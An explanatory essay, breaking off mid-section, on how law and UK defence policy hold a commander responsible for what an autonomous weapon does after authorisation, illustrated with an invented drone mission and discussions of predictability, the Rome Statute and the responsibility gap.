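# Holding a commander responsible for what an autonomous system does after the order

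## Commanders, orders and autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine that takes a goal from a person and chooses its own actions to reach it. Armed forces can use such machines for reconnaissance, bomb disposal, supply and attack. An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person activates it.

Commanders answer for the force they order, and the UK has kept that rule for autonomous systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a policy document better known as JSP 936, leaves responsibility with humans on the ground that only humans are moral agents. So a commander who gives an authorisation, a decision to send a system on a particular mission within stated limits, answers for what the system does next. Whether that is fair depends on the predictability assumption, the rarely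 stated premise that after authorisation the system will behave as the commander had good reason to expect. This assumption can hold for one system and fail for another, and it can fail for the same system when conditions change, for example when it snows.

### An invented mission

In a deliberately simple hypothetical mission, a commander has intelligence that the enemy has moved air-defence vehicles into a 4 km by 4 km square of farmland. She sends an armed drone to search the square for 30 minutes and attack any air-defence vehicle it finds, without any further human decision.

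1. Design. Years earlier, engineers train the drone's software on sensor images of vehicles. They fix the target profile, a general description of what counts as a target, and the score at which a match is good enough to fire on.
2. Authorisation. The commander reviews what her staff know about the square, settles the type of target, the area and the period, and approves the mission. She can still change any of these, or wait.
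3. Launch. An operator loads the limits, switches on the search-and-attack mode and launches the drone. *After this moment the commander can no longer choose the target.*
4. Search. The drone flies over the square while its software compares each object in view with the target profile.
5. Attack. In minute 19, say, an object scores above the threshold and the drone fires.

If the radio link holds, the commander may be able to recall the drone after launch, but a recall ends the mission and does not let her choose a different vehicle. She approved a description, a place and a period rather than a particular vehicle, and the vehicle that happened to match the description triggered the strike.

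The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, draws the line in the same place. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC says an attack begins at activation, after which the system needs no human intervention to select and engage targets, but acknowledges that others see it differently. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain that in practice people can decide to use force further in advance than with traditional weapons, relying on assumptions about the circumstances when the weapon strikes. In the invented mission, those assumptions have to hold for half an hour. A lorry at 40 km/h crosses the square in six minutes, so by minute 19 the vehicles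 inside it may be entirely different from the ones in the commander's intelligence.

The mission's targets are typical for autonomous weapons. Air-defence vehicles are military by nature, and the ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against such targets, including incoming missiles, radars and warships. In other respects the mission goes beyond common practice. Many of today's autonomous weapons stay fixed in one place, most operate only where there are no civilians, and almost all have a human operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The hypothetical drone flies over farmland and fires without anyone approving its shots.

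### Automated and autonomous

Paragraph 32 of JSP 936 distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system can run with little human involvement, but it performs only pre-programmed actions. An autonomous system works from high-level goals that human operators set. It perceives its surroundings and can choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, although a human may still be overseeing it. It may also contain machine learning that lets it change its own actions. The ministry adds that the overall activity of such a system may be predictable while "individual actions may not be".

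This is a working description, and the UK Ministry of Defence concedes that no definition is universally accepted. It still matters in Britain because the ministry treats Part 1 of JSP 936 as its principal policy framework for adopting AI. The document also describes a continuum from manual through automatic to fully autonomous operation, and a single machine can operate at several points on it. The hypothetical drone might follow fixed waypoints to the square, which is automatic behaviour, and then search it autonomously.

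Under the definition, an autonomous system's overall activity may be predictable, but this isn't guaranteed. According to a footnote to the same paragraph, project teams should aim to make autonomous systems "sufficiently explainable and predictable". If nobody can predict a system's individual actions, the system can be sufficiently predictable only in some other sense, which the footnote doesn't specify.

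The British definition also differs from the one that dominates the debate about weapons. The ICRC's definition depends on whether a human picks the target, so a landmine counts as a crude autonomous weapon, while a drone that only navigates for itself does not. Under JSP 936, a simple mine looks automated rather than autonomous, because it does one pre-programmed thing when someone treads on it. The mine's owner knows exactly how it will behave but not whom it will kill. The invented drone is autonomous under both definitions, so its commander can't be sure what will turn up in the square or how the software will classify it.

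*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, uses the term "predictability problem" for the difficulty of anticipating how AI systems will behave in use, even when they function as designed. Software built to fire on objects that score above a threshold could work as designed and still fire on an unusual farm vehicle.

### Three things called predictability

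People who argue about whether autonomous systems are predictable often mean different things by "predictable". It helps to separate knowing each action in advance, knowing the range of possible effects, and knowing how often errors occur.

The commander cannot know beforehand which vehicle the drone will strike, or where and when. The ICRC (2019) called the consequences of using autonomous weapons unpredictable for this reason, and added that the problem grows as the task and surroundings become more complex and as the weapon gets more freedom in time and space. The commander sent a searching drone because she did not know where each vehicle would be. Had she known, she could have used a weapon that flies to a map reference. One participant in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), a study of what people mean when they feel able to predict an AI system, made a similar point, saying "I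 wonder what the point of having it is" about systems that are too predictable.

Knowing the range of possible effects is a weaker demand, since the commander must know every strike that could happen but need not know which one will. The ICRC asks for this when it expects commanders to assess in advance every possible strike across the whole area and period, which it thinks is possible only under strict constraints. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise requires measures that limit a system's behaviour, for instance in place, time or function, so that people can quantify the risk better. If the drone carries two missiles and cannot fire outside the square or after minute 30, the range of possible strikes is fairly small, but it still includes strikes on anything in the 16 square kilometres that the software could mistake for an air-defence vehicle.

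Knowing how often errors occur provides some of the information that the range leaves out. JSP 936 relies heavily on this kind of knowledge. The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain a machine-learning system's individual decisions in terms a human would understand, but argues that testers can still establish the overall level of risk. It also allows a system to be called "reliable" without entirely predictable outputs, as long as its behaviour meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria.

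A commander who knows a system's error rate can have good reason to expect that something might go wrong during a campaign, but cannot tell when. Suppose, for illustration, that tests showed one wrongful attack in every hundred missions. If she ordered fifty missions, and errors were independent between missions, the chance of at least one wrongful attack would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. That rate, however, was measured under test conditions. Holland Michel (2021) warns in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, that autonomous systems will not always perform in real use as they did in testing, and that some of their failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

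The ministry and the ICRC disagree partly about technology, but mostly about whether a well-measured frequency counts as knowing what a weapon will do. The ICRC notes that predictions about complex swarms, groups of machines whose joint behaviour may emerge only in use, would have to rest on probability distributions. It finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the effects. The ministry allows that some systems can tolerate a level of incorrect outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable, although it also says that in some applications the uncertainty will be too great and nobody may adopt AI for them.

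A system can be predictable in any of the three senses without working well. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out that predictability differs from reliability because a failure can be predictable. A drone that fired on every fire engine would be predictable, but it would be a terrible weapon. A commander may feel that they know a machine after a dozen uneventful flights, but that feeling is evidence about the commander rather than the machine.

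### A shell, a missile and a lieutenant

Commanders cannot predict every effect of an ordinary weapon exactly. A gunner who fires an artillery shell chooses the aim point, and the shell lands somewhere near it. Gunners don't know the exact spot beforehand, but they know how widely shells of that type scatter. The scatter depends on things like wind, barrel wear and propellant, not on what the objects on the ground look like, so a shell will not veer towards a tractor because it resembles a launcher. The gunner therefore has a good idea of both the range of effects and the frequency of errors, and a human has chosen the target.

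Brimstone, a British anti-vehicle missile, comes closer to the drone. According to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*, a laser can guide it to a target, or it can identify one for itself. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that in indirect mode the missile flies to a pre-programmed "kill box" beyond the pilot's line of sight, where a radar seeker produces high-resolution images and recognition algorithms search them for a vehicle. A 2006 briefing to the Precision Strike Association lists what the crew sets for a launch: the target's position, the points at which the search starts and stops, the point of self-destruction, and the attack mode. In indirect mode, Brimstone appears to meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and it has been in service since 2005.

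CSIS gives the missile a hit rate of over 98% in Libya in 2011, and the head of the Royal Air Force told members of Parliament that it "did exactly what we expected". The predictability assumption held in combat, but this is weaker support for the invented drone than it seems. The figure covers laser-guided shots as well as any in which the missile searched for its own target. It also measures only whether missiles struck their targets, which is little guide to how a seeker would treat a box with a school bus in it. The missile's flight is also much shorter, since the early versions had a range of up to 20 km, which takes about a minute at the speed of sound, compared with the drone's half hour.

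In trials of a later version of Brimstone, crews fired 11 missiles and one missed, because the shot was so short that the missile had too little time to acquire its target. Once engineers understand a failure like that, they can account for it in the rules for using the weapon. The two technologies are also being combined. Think Defence, a British defence website, reports that in October 2026 the ministry said clearances were in place to support the use of Brimstone 3 on Protector, a Royal Air Force drone.

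The commander could also give the same order to a lieutenant with a patrol. She cannot predict his individual actions, and no software keeps him inside the square, yet armies have long relied on such orders. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) builds on this relationship to argue that command can secure responsibility without constant direct control. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which patients state what doctors should do once they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would deliberate beforehand, without time pressure, and write down what the system may do. To earn that authority, they would first work extensively with the system in simulations, exercises and trials.

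A drone differs from a lieutenant in at least two ways that weaken the comparison. A lieutenant who finds a field hospital beside the launcher can grasp what the order was for, ask for new instructions or refuse to fire, and if he fires anyway, he can be held responsible himself. With the drone, there is no such person between the commander and the strike. People are also good at predicting how other people will go wrong, but much worse at predicting the mistakes of recognition software. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that such software can respond to different features of the data than a human would. A tired lieutenant might mistake one launcher for another in poor light, but software might do so in perfect light because of a shadow. Devitt herself leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

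### Grounds for an expectation

A commander bases her expectations of a lieutenant on his training and on knowing him, but she has to base her expectations of a drone largely on other people's engineering work. Four terms from that work recur whenever someone tries to justify sending a system out.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers designed a system to work and showed that it does. For the drone, it might cover daylight, dry ground, and certain heights and vehicle models. The ministry cautions that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside this domain or guarantee that it will be error-free inside it. The domain is separate from the authorised use, which is the targets, area, time and conditions for which a commander may use the system. A commander could stay within her authority and still send the drone into snow, where it has never been tested.

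Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that those requirements suit the real use. If a drone is required to recognise a certain launcher from 2 km away, testers can verify that with launchers on a range. Validation would include checking whether the drone also needs to tell a working launcher from a burnt-out one. JSP 936 requires testers to cover the whole operational design domain, including its edges and realistic rare cases, and to show that the system behaves safely when inputs fall outside it.

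An assurance case combines the results into a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. A claim might be that the drone will not fire outside its square. The evidence might be a mathematical proof about the software that controls firing, plus flight tests with a jammed satellite signal. The argument has to establish that this evidence is enough, and it is often the weak part. For example, a hundred flawless flights over a desert range are little evidence of how the drone will behave over farmland. The ministry wants confidence in a system to match how much people rely on it, and it leaves the risk owner, the named person who accepts the system's remaining risk, to judge whether the evidence is adequate.

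Each of these tools can help the commander know the range of effects or the frequency of errors, but none will let her know which vehicle the drone will strike in minute 19. Whether that matters depends on what responsibility requires. On the account Devitt gives, people are morally responsible for a decision only if, among other conditions, they could reasonably foresee its consequences. But "consequences" could mean this strike on this vehicle, a strike somewhere in the square, or an error at some known rate. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, asks what level of predictability is appropriate for an AI weapon in a given use. For the commander, the prior question is which kind of predictability responsibility requires and what would show that it is present.

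## What the law assumes about behaviour after the order

The three legal texts that matter most to a British commander rely on the predictability assumption without stating it. They are Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on how armed forces may fight; the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC); and the UK's *International Criminal Court Act 2001*, which makes the Rome Statute's war crimes offences under domestic law. These texts refer to people who know, intend, expect and control things. The assumption is implicit in those verbs, because a commander can hardly expect or intend the results of an attack if she has no idea what her weapon will do.

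Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, does not explicitly require people to understand a weapon's technology. But they hold that users can obey the ban on indiscriminate attacks only if they sufficiently foresee the weapon's likely effects. What a commander must foresee, and how well, depends on which rule the commander is accused of breaking.

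### Attacks whose effects nobody can limit

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which bans indiscriminate attacks, is the nearest thing to a predictability rule. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a kind of weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

This rule requires the commander to be able to limit the drone's possible effects to strikes on lawful targets and whatever incidental harm the law tolerates. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, quotes a stricter view, that people cannot meet their obligations unless they can foresee that a weapon will engage only legal targets. Taken literally, "only" would rule out any weapon whose recognition software sometimes makes mistakes, as all such software probably does.

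Nobody has agreed on a tolerable error rate. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time is indiscriminate, and whether human performance is the right benchmark, but they doubt that anyone can fully answer these questions in the abstract. The 5% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that a drone overlooks one launcher in twenty, which makes it less effective, or that it mistakes one tractor in twenty for a launcher, in which case it could soon fire both its missiles at farmers.

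The invented mission also raises a doubt under Article 51, which forbids attackers to treat distinct military objectives as a single one. If three launchers stand in different corners of the square, it is unclear whether sending one drone after all of them is indiscriminate or a lawful attack on one air-defence battery. Bo and colleagues raise this problem for any autonomous weapon with several targets and leave it open.

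Article 51 also bans attacks that "may be expected to cause" civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. An attack that turns out to cause excessive harm does not break this rule unless someone should have expected the harm. If only the commander's actual expectations counted, a commander who knew nothing about her drone would not break the rule, because she would expect nothing bad of it. A separate duty to take precautions and the standard many lawyers apply together close this loophole. Under that standard, she is judged by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available. But if nobody knows how the drone treats farm machinery, a reasonable commander would have no information from which to predict what it will do around it.

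The ICRC's 2021 position recommends that states expressly ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in a way that prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects, notably because the effects would be indiscriminate. It also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people, but Pacholska observed in 2022 that states had not received this proposal enthusiastically. For the remaining autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on factors such as targets, area and duration.

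Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51's rule against weapons whose effects nobody can limit makes a weapon illegal by itself, or whether a weapon becomes illegal only when a specific treaty or custom prohibits it. The express ban proposed by the ICRC would settle the point, although "sufficiently" would still need a threshold. Some states have told Bo and colleagues that they would never deploy weapons that go on learning in use. The ICRC's proposal is not law, so a court would have to judge a commander who used an unpredictable weapon today under the existing rules.

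### Direct criminal liability

A commander can break those rules without committing a war crime. *Duty of commanders*, an entry in an online guide to humanitarian law, warns against confusing her duties under that law with her duties under the Rome Statute. The two differ mostly in the commander's state of mind.

Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, or to intentionally launch an attack "in the knowledge that such attack will cause" civilian harm that is clearly excessive. Article 30 sets the general standard of intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Section 66 of the *International Criminal Court Act 2001* repeats this test almost word for word.

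Much depends on the word "will". A commander who sends the drone to kill farmers intends their deaths. A commander who only wants to hit the launchers, but is practically certain that the drone will hit farmers, also intends their deaths in law. A commander who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of hitting a farmer is aware that it *may* happen, not that it will.

ICC judges have been inconsistent on whether Article 30 of the Rome Statute covers dolus eventualis, the state of mind of someone who foresees that a forbidden result is likely and goes ahead anyway, reconciled to it. *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (Badar, 2009) recounts that a pre-trial chamber ruled in January 2007 that it does. In September 2008 the same chamber refrained from relying on the concept in another case. By 2014 the Appeals Chamber required virtual certainty, according to *A Weapon is No Subordinate*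 (Spadaro, 2023, Journal of International Criminal Justice). Some room for argument remains because Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and lawyers dispute whether the word "intentionally" in Article 8 provides otherwise.

Additional Protocol I sets a lower bar for its grave breaches, the violations that states must punish as crimes. The attacker must have acted "wilfully", which according to the ICRC's commentary includes recklessness, or accepting that a result might happen without being certain that it will. The commentary excludes ordinary negligence, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia made the same distinction. Bo and colleagues conclude that a commander who foresaw that the drone might strike indiscriminately, and launched it anyway, might be guilty under the protocol but not under the Rome Statute.

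The prosecutor would face a difficulty because the protocol's specific offence of launching an indiscriminate attack requires knowledge that the attack *will* cause excessive harm. To rely on recklessness, the prosecutor would have to argue that the commander made civilians the object of attack, even though she was targeting launchers. The protocol also requires that the attack killed or injured someone, whereas the Rome Statute's crime of directing an attack against civilians does not.

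A British prosecutor could in principle try either standard. The 2001 Act uses the Rome Statute's definitions. Its sentence is the penalty for murder where the crime involves murder, and up to 30 years' imprisonment otherwise. The Geneva Conventions Act 1957 punishes grave breaches, and Parliament extended it to the protocol in 1995, so recklessness could be enough under that Act.

The commander's assumption that the system will behave predictably can protect her even if it is badly founded. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it negates the required mental element, and the article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. If she sincerely believed that the drone would fire only on launchers, she did not know that it would kill farmers. A prosecutor could challenge her sincerity, for example with evidence that she used the drone in circumstances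 its manual ruled out.

Her state of mind matters again after launch if she can watch the drone and recall it. Suppose she sees it turn towards a farmyard and does nothing. It's unclear whether that counts as committing a war crime, because the drafters of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, so the Statute doesn't contain one. British law may be stricter, because section 69 of the *International Criminal Court Act 2001* provides that an "act" includes an omission unless the context requires otherwise.

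### Command responsibility and the missing subordinate

Carelessness is enough for liability in one part of the law of war crimes, command responsibility, which makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they knew, or "should have known", that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power. Section 65 of the UK Act adopts the same test and treats such a commander as having aided and abetted the offence.

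The "should have known" doctrine concerns what a commander's forces do, and a drone isn't a member of them. This makes the standard hard to apply to a commander who trusted a drone without good reason, even though it seems to suit her case. Buchan and Tsagourias argued in 2020 that this need not matter, because a commander's control over an autonomous weapon "resembles and replicates" her control over soldiers. She can withdraw the weapon, replace it, change its instructions, or limit where and when it operates. Spadaro replies that armed forces make the same decisions about all their weapons, and nobody suggests that the others are subordinates.

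The ICC's account of control also supports Spadaro. In the *Bemba* case, the judges listed signs that a commander has effective control over forces, including the power to promote and discipline them, control over finances, and representing the movement's ideology. Few of these make sense for a machine. People may still be drawn to the analogy, since a study Spadaro cites found that staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator.

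Command responsibility is derivative, so a superior is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. This is a problem for autonomous systems because war crimes have a mental element, and a drone has no intentions. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the physical act should be enough, because a superior may be liable even when the subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro rejects this comparison because such excuses are exceptional among soldiers, whereas no machine can form the required intent.

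The doctrine also obliges superiors to punish offenders or report them to the authorities. Buchan and Tsagourias think that deactivating or reprogramming a weapon could count as punishment, while Spadaro objects that it neither deters nor rehabilitates. A commander cannot perform this duty when the offender is a machine, which suggests that the doctrine was not made for autonomous weapons.

Spadaro's view is the more convincing reading of the current law. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids courts to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. That rule covers crimes rather than forms of liability, but courts would probably also be reluctant to treat a drone as a soldier. States could change the law, and some scholars have proposed how. Spadaro doubts that states should, because a person nominally in charge of a machine would then always be liable, whether or not they were at fault.

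The operator who launches the drone can fill the vacant place of the human subordinate only if the operator commits a crime. If the drone's autonomy kept the operator from knowing what it would hit, the operator has committed no crime, and the commander is not liable either. But an operator who launches the drone knowing that it will attack farmers commits a war crime. The commander is then liable if she should have known what the operator was about to do, though the law does not punish her for misjudging what the drone itself would do.

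### When the state answers

Different rules apply to states. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that the law attributes to it and that breaches one of its obligations, and in principle nobody has to prove a guilty mind. A commander is an organ of the state, so her orders count as the state's conduct even if she exceeds her authority.

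Predictability can still matter, depending on the particular obligation at stake. The principle of distinction requires states to attack only military targets. Pacholska argues that a state does not breach it when its forces attack civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake, though she acknowledges that the support for this is modest. In 2005 a commission that heard claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but saw no evidence that Eritrea intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London, in a case about arms exports, described the principle as a ban on *intentional* attacks. Other scholars read the principle as purely objective, so that a mistaken attack is a breach however reasonable the mistake.

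Pacholska tests her view on an imagined military base with an automated defence system. The system treats people as threats if they carry weapons inside a set perimeter and behave in a hostile way, for example by ignoring warnings. One night, villagers fleeing from fighters approach the base with machetes for protection and keep going despite lights and loudspeakers. If the commander has human sentries check and they confirm the threat, an order to fire is a tragic mistake but arguably not a breach. If the system fires by itself, the state has committed a breach, because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target. On her account, the wrongful conduct was the commander's decision to use such a system at all.

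This reasoning poses a problem for the invented mission, in which nobody looks at the vehicle before the drone fires. The commander could argue that no human check was feasible, perhaps because the enemy was jamming the radio link. But if a check was feasible and she skipped it for convenience, the state could be in breach even though the drone worked as designed.

Governments disagree about malfunctions too. The United States maintains that unintended harm from an accident or equipment failure is not in itself a violation of humanitarian law. Bo and colleagues report that Switzerland argues states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including after malfunctions and unexpected outcomes. According to Pacholska, lawyers usually excuse the state for a simple mechanical failure, which they treat as an event beyond its control, but a design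 fault that the state overlooked could make it responsible. Software that mistakes a harvester for a launcher without malfunctioning is hard to place in either category.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes serious harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote about such gaps in 2004, with learning machines in mind, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Bo later examined it through the mental element of the war crime of attacking civilians. Put together, the moral and legal strands give an argument like this:

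1. Armed forces may justly fight only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the killings in a war.
2. It is fair to hold people responsible for a killing only if they intended it, foresaw it, or should have foreseen it.
3. Autonomous weapons will sometimes kill people in ways that no commander, operator or developer intended or could have foreseen.
4. The weapon can't be held responsible either, because it cannot be guilty and nobody can punish it.
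5. So autonomous weapons will sometimes kill people without anyone being fairly responsible.
6. So armed forces may not justly use them.

The legal gap is wider than the moral one. A commander who took a foreseen risk with farmers' lives is plainly to blame, yet the ICC might have to acquit her. Bo and colleagues note that if the court recognised dolus eventualis, it could convict users who accepted a high probability of an unlawful attack. That would narrow the legal gap, but it would not cover killings that nobody could foresee.

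Whether a killing counts as unforeseeable depends on how specific the foresight must be. Bo and colleagues apply to these weapons the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with tightly connected parts will inevitably fail if they run for long enough. On this theory, a failure of some kind is foreseeable. If responsibility requires foresight of the particular strike, there will be many gaps in responsibility. Requiring only knowledge that errors happen at some rate would leave few gaps, but it would make commanders responsible for nearly every accident in war.

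One reply is that knowingly using an unpredictable weapon is itself culpable. A driver who shuts his eyes on a busy street can't foresee whom he will hit, and nobody thinks that excuses him. The commander's fault likewise lies in the decision to use the weapon. This seems right for weapons she knows are unpredictable, and it fits the ban that the ICRC wants. It is less convincing for a weapon that passed its tests and legal review, and that everyone had good reason to think they understood. Even where the reply works, it establishes recklessness, which may not be enough for a conviction at the ICC.

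Another reply is that human subordinates are unpredictable too, and armies use them anyway. This shows that unpredictability alone doesn't create a responsibility gap. But a lieutenant who commits a massacre is responsible for it himself, and his commander is also liable if she should have foreseen it. Sparrow instead compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do. The reply therefore leaves the gap open when the unpredictable subordinate is a machine.

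The UK government denies that there is any legal gap, and Pacholska holds that a state always retains responsibility through the commander who authorises the weapon. Her own analysis leaves an exception, though, because a state is responsible only if it has breached an obligation, and she thinks that some reasonable mistakes are not breaches. Governments often compensate victims in such cases without admitting legal responsibility. Payment can help a bereaved family, but it doesn't meet Sparrow's requirement that someone be identified as having done wrong.

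The argument's opening premise is perhaps its weakest point. Ordinary war already includes killings for which nobody is to blame, such as those based on false but convincing intelligence, and few people conclude that all war is therefore unjust. Pacholska points out that reasonable mistakes leave a responsibility gap whether the bad information came from software or from a sentry. Autonomous weapons could change how often this happens. Hundreds of blameless errors in a campaign, rather than one, would suggest that someone was wrong to field the weapon.

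### The mission in three versions

The table shows which states of mind are enough under each route. The column on command responsibility covers crimes by human subordinates, because a drone cannot commit a crime.

| The commander's state of mind | War crime under the Rome Statute or the 2001 Act | Grave breach of Additional Protocol I | Command responsibility for a human subordinate's crime | State responsibility |
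|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain that it would happen | Yes | Yes, if someone is killed or injured | Yes | Yes |
| Foresaw a risk and took it (recklessness) | Probably not | Possibly | Yes | Usually |
| Should have foreseen it (negligence) | No | No | Yes | Often, for inadequate precautions |
| Could not have foreseen it | No | No | No | Disputed |

Suppose that in minute 19 the software misclassifies a combine harvester's raised unloading pipe as a launch tube, and the drone fires on the harvester and kills the driver.

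**The commander foresaw the error.** She had read a trial report that described this mistake, and she knew that farmers were harvesting in the square. She put the chance of a mistaken strike at one in five and sent the drone anyway. Morally this is the easiest case, but in law she has a fair chance of acquittal. Neither the ICC nor a British court applying section 66 would be likely to convict her, because one in five is far below virtual certainty. Under the protocol, a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless. If that argument succeeded, she would be a human subordinate who had committed a crime, and her own superior could be liable for failing to stop her. The state would probably be in breach too, for an indiscriminate attack or inadequate precautions.

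If she keeps giving the order, the chance that the drone kills at least one harvester driver rises to about 89% over ten independent missions and about 99.9% over thirty. She is then virtually certain that the drone will kill a driver at some point, though not on any given day. Article 30 does not specify whether to count by the mission or by the campaign. Article 8's rule on excessive harm refers to knowledge about "such attack", which suggests counting one attack at a time. A good reason to count that way is that any general who fights a long war with ordinary artillery can be virtually certain that some shells will kill civilians. But it also means that a commander could avoid liability for a very predictable death by spreading the risk over many attacks, each with a low enough chance of causing it.

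**She could have foreseen it.** The warning about raised pipes was on page 40 of the drone's manual, and she never read it. This is negligence, which is not enough for a war crime under the protocol or the Rome Statute. She would be liable under Article 28 if she had carelessly overlooked a crime by the operator, but the operator hadn't read the warning either and so committed no crime. Any other liability she has depends on national law. Some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently, while others treat failures like hers as disciplinary or administrative offences. The state could still be responsible under international law for her failure to take precautions, because the information was available and reading the manual was clearly feasible.

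A commander's responsibility depends partly on who was careless. Bo and colleagues argue that no one person can know everything about a complex weapon, so users may assume that the people before them acted in good faith, for example by testing it properly. If a trial team saw a problem and left it out of the manual, the team was negligent, and the commander may have been unable to foresee the error. Even if the warning did reach her, negligence can be hard to prove, because people tend to trust automated systems too much and watch them too little, and a confusing display can hide the risk from someone trying to do the job well.

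**Nobody could have foreseen it.** The testers had included harvesters with raised pipes, and the drone ignored all of them. But that morning a farmer had bolted a spare fuel tank to the roof of his harvester, and the tank, the pipe and a cloud of dust together scored above the threshold. No one is criminally liable, because intent and knowledge both require that a person could foresee the result. The state has probably not violated the law either on the American view, but on the Swiss view it might be responsible for the result.

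Pacholska thinks it would be unfair to put a commander before the military justice system when a complex weapon passed its review and then failed in conditions like those of its tests. She suggests treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state, so that the state would answer for their conduct without anyone having to find the commander at fault. This would go beyond how lawyers apply the rules today. She has in mind machines that can rewrite their own rules of operation, which the invented drone can't do, but the unfairness that worries her doesn't depend on that ability.

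Spadaro points out that the first malfunction may produce no war crime, but it puts the commander and the operator on notice, and they may have to stop using the drone until engineers have corrected it. If they launch it again the next morning without asking what happened, they would be taking a foreseen risk of killing a second farmer. How much they have been warned about depends on whether anyone can work out what caused the software's error. Unless investigators can trace it to the fuel tank, the commander knows only that the drone sometimes kills farmers, and not what to avoid.

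## How the UK assigns accountability for autonomous systems

The UK Ministry of Defence wants named people to be accountable for an autonomous system's data, design, risks and use before anyone launches it. It starts years earlier than the courts, which judge a commander after someone has died and mostly consider what the commander knew. Three documents set out most of the ministry's policy: a policy paper from 2022, a submission to the United Nations from 2024, and JSP 936, which turns the policy into instructions for staff.

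None of the three creates a criminal offence. Someone who ignores JSP 936 breaks an internal rule, and the directive sets no penalty for that. But if people follow it, the commander's expectations are more likely to be sound, and there will be a record of who accepted which risk.

### Context-appropriate human involvement

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets the central test. It does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. The form of involvement depends on the system and its use. A person might supervise the weapon in real time, or people might control it by setting its operational parameters in advance.

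Under the second option, nobody has to approve the shot. The commander in the invented mission has set the drone's parameters, so her mission could pass the test. The ministry's example is a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, whose defences may have to fire faster than a person could react. This is a good argument for letting the ship's defences fire without approval, since few harmless objects approach a warship at that speed. It is a poor argument for the drone, because farmland is full of harmless vehicles and a drone with half an hour and a working radio link has time to send someone a photograph.

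Officials are supposed to use context to tell such cases apart. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2024) lists some relevant factors, including the purpose of the mission, the surroundings, the possible threats, the time involved and the risks in how the system behaves. It adds that human involvement must result in "meaningful human control", which requires qualified and experienced people who can influence, direct or limit what the system does. It gives no number for any of these factors, so one official could cite the list to accept a square 4 km across and reject one 40 km across, while another could cite it to accept both.

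The government also told the UN that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. This promise is narrow because the government defines such weapons as ones that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. If setting the parameters counts as involvement, and British policy always makes some human accountable, very few weapons would be fully autonomous. The invented drone would probably fall outside the definition, even though it chooses its own target and fires without human approval.

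The United Kingdom sees "no gap in the application of IHL" (international humanitarian law) to autonomy in weapons, and regards the existing framework as suitable. The existing rules clearly apply to a strike on a combine harvester, but they can apply without making anyone guilty of it. The ministry's 2022 paper acknowledges this more openly, listing the responsibility gap among the challenges the ministry has to deal with.

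### Who answers for what

JSP 936 is the ministry's main tool for closing that gap. Under paragraph 56, the operator and the duty holder (a person who manages activities that could endanger life) are not solely responsible for how an AI system behaves. The chain of officials and officers who govern a project must name responsible people at every level. Paragraph 57 applies this even to individual elements, such as the correctness of the training data. For every agreed use, someone must also record where humans are involved and who is ultimately responsible and accountable, and must review both if the use changes.

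The ministry's Top Level Budget organisations are responsible for much of the work. These are the large bodies among which the ministry divides its money, such as the headquarters of the armed services. Each must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The table lists the main people and their responsibilities under the policy.

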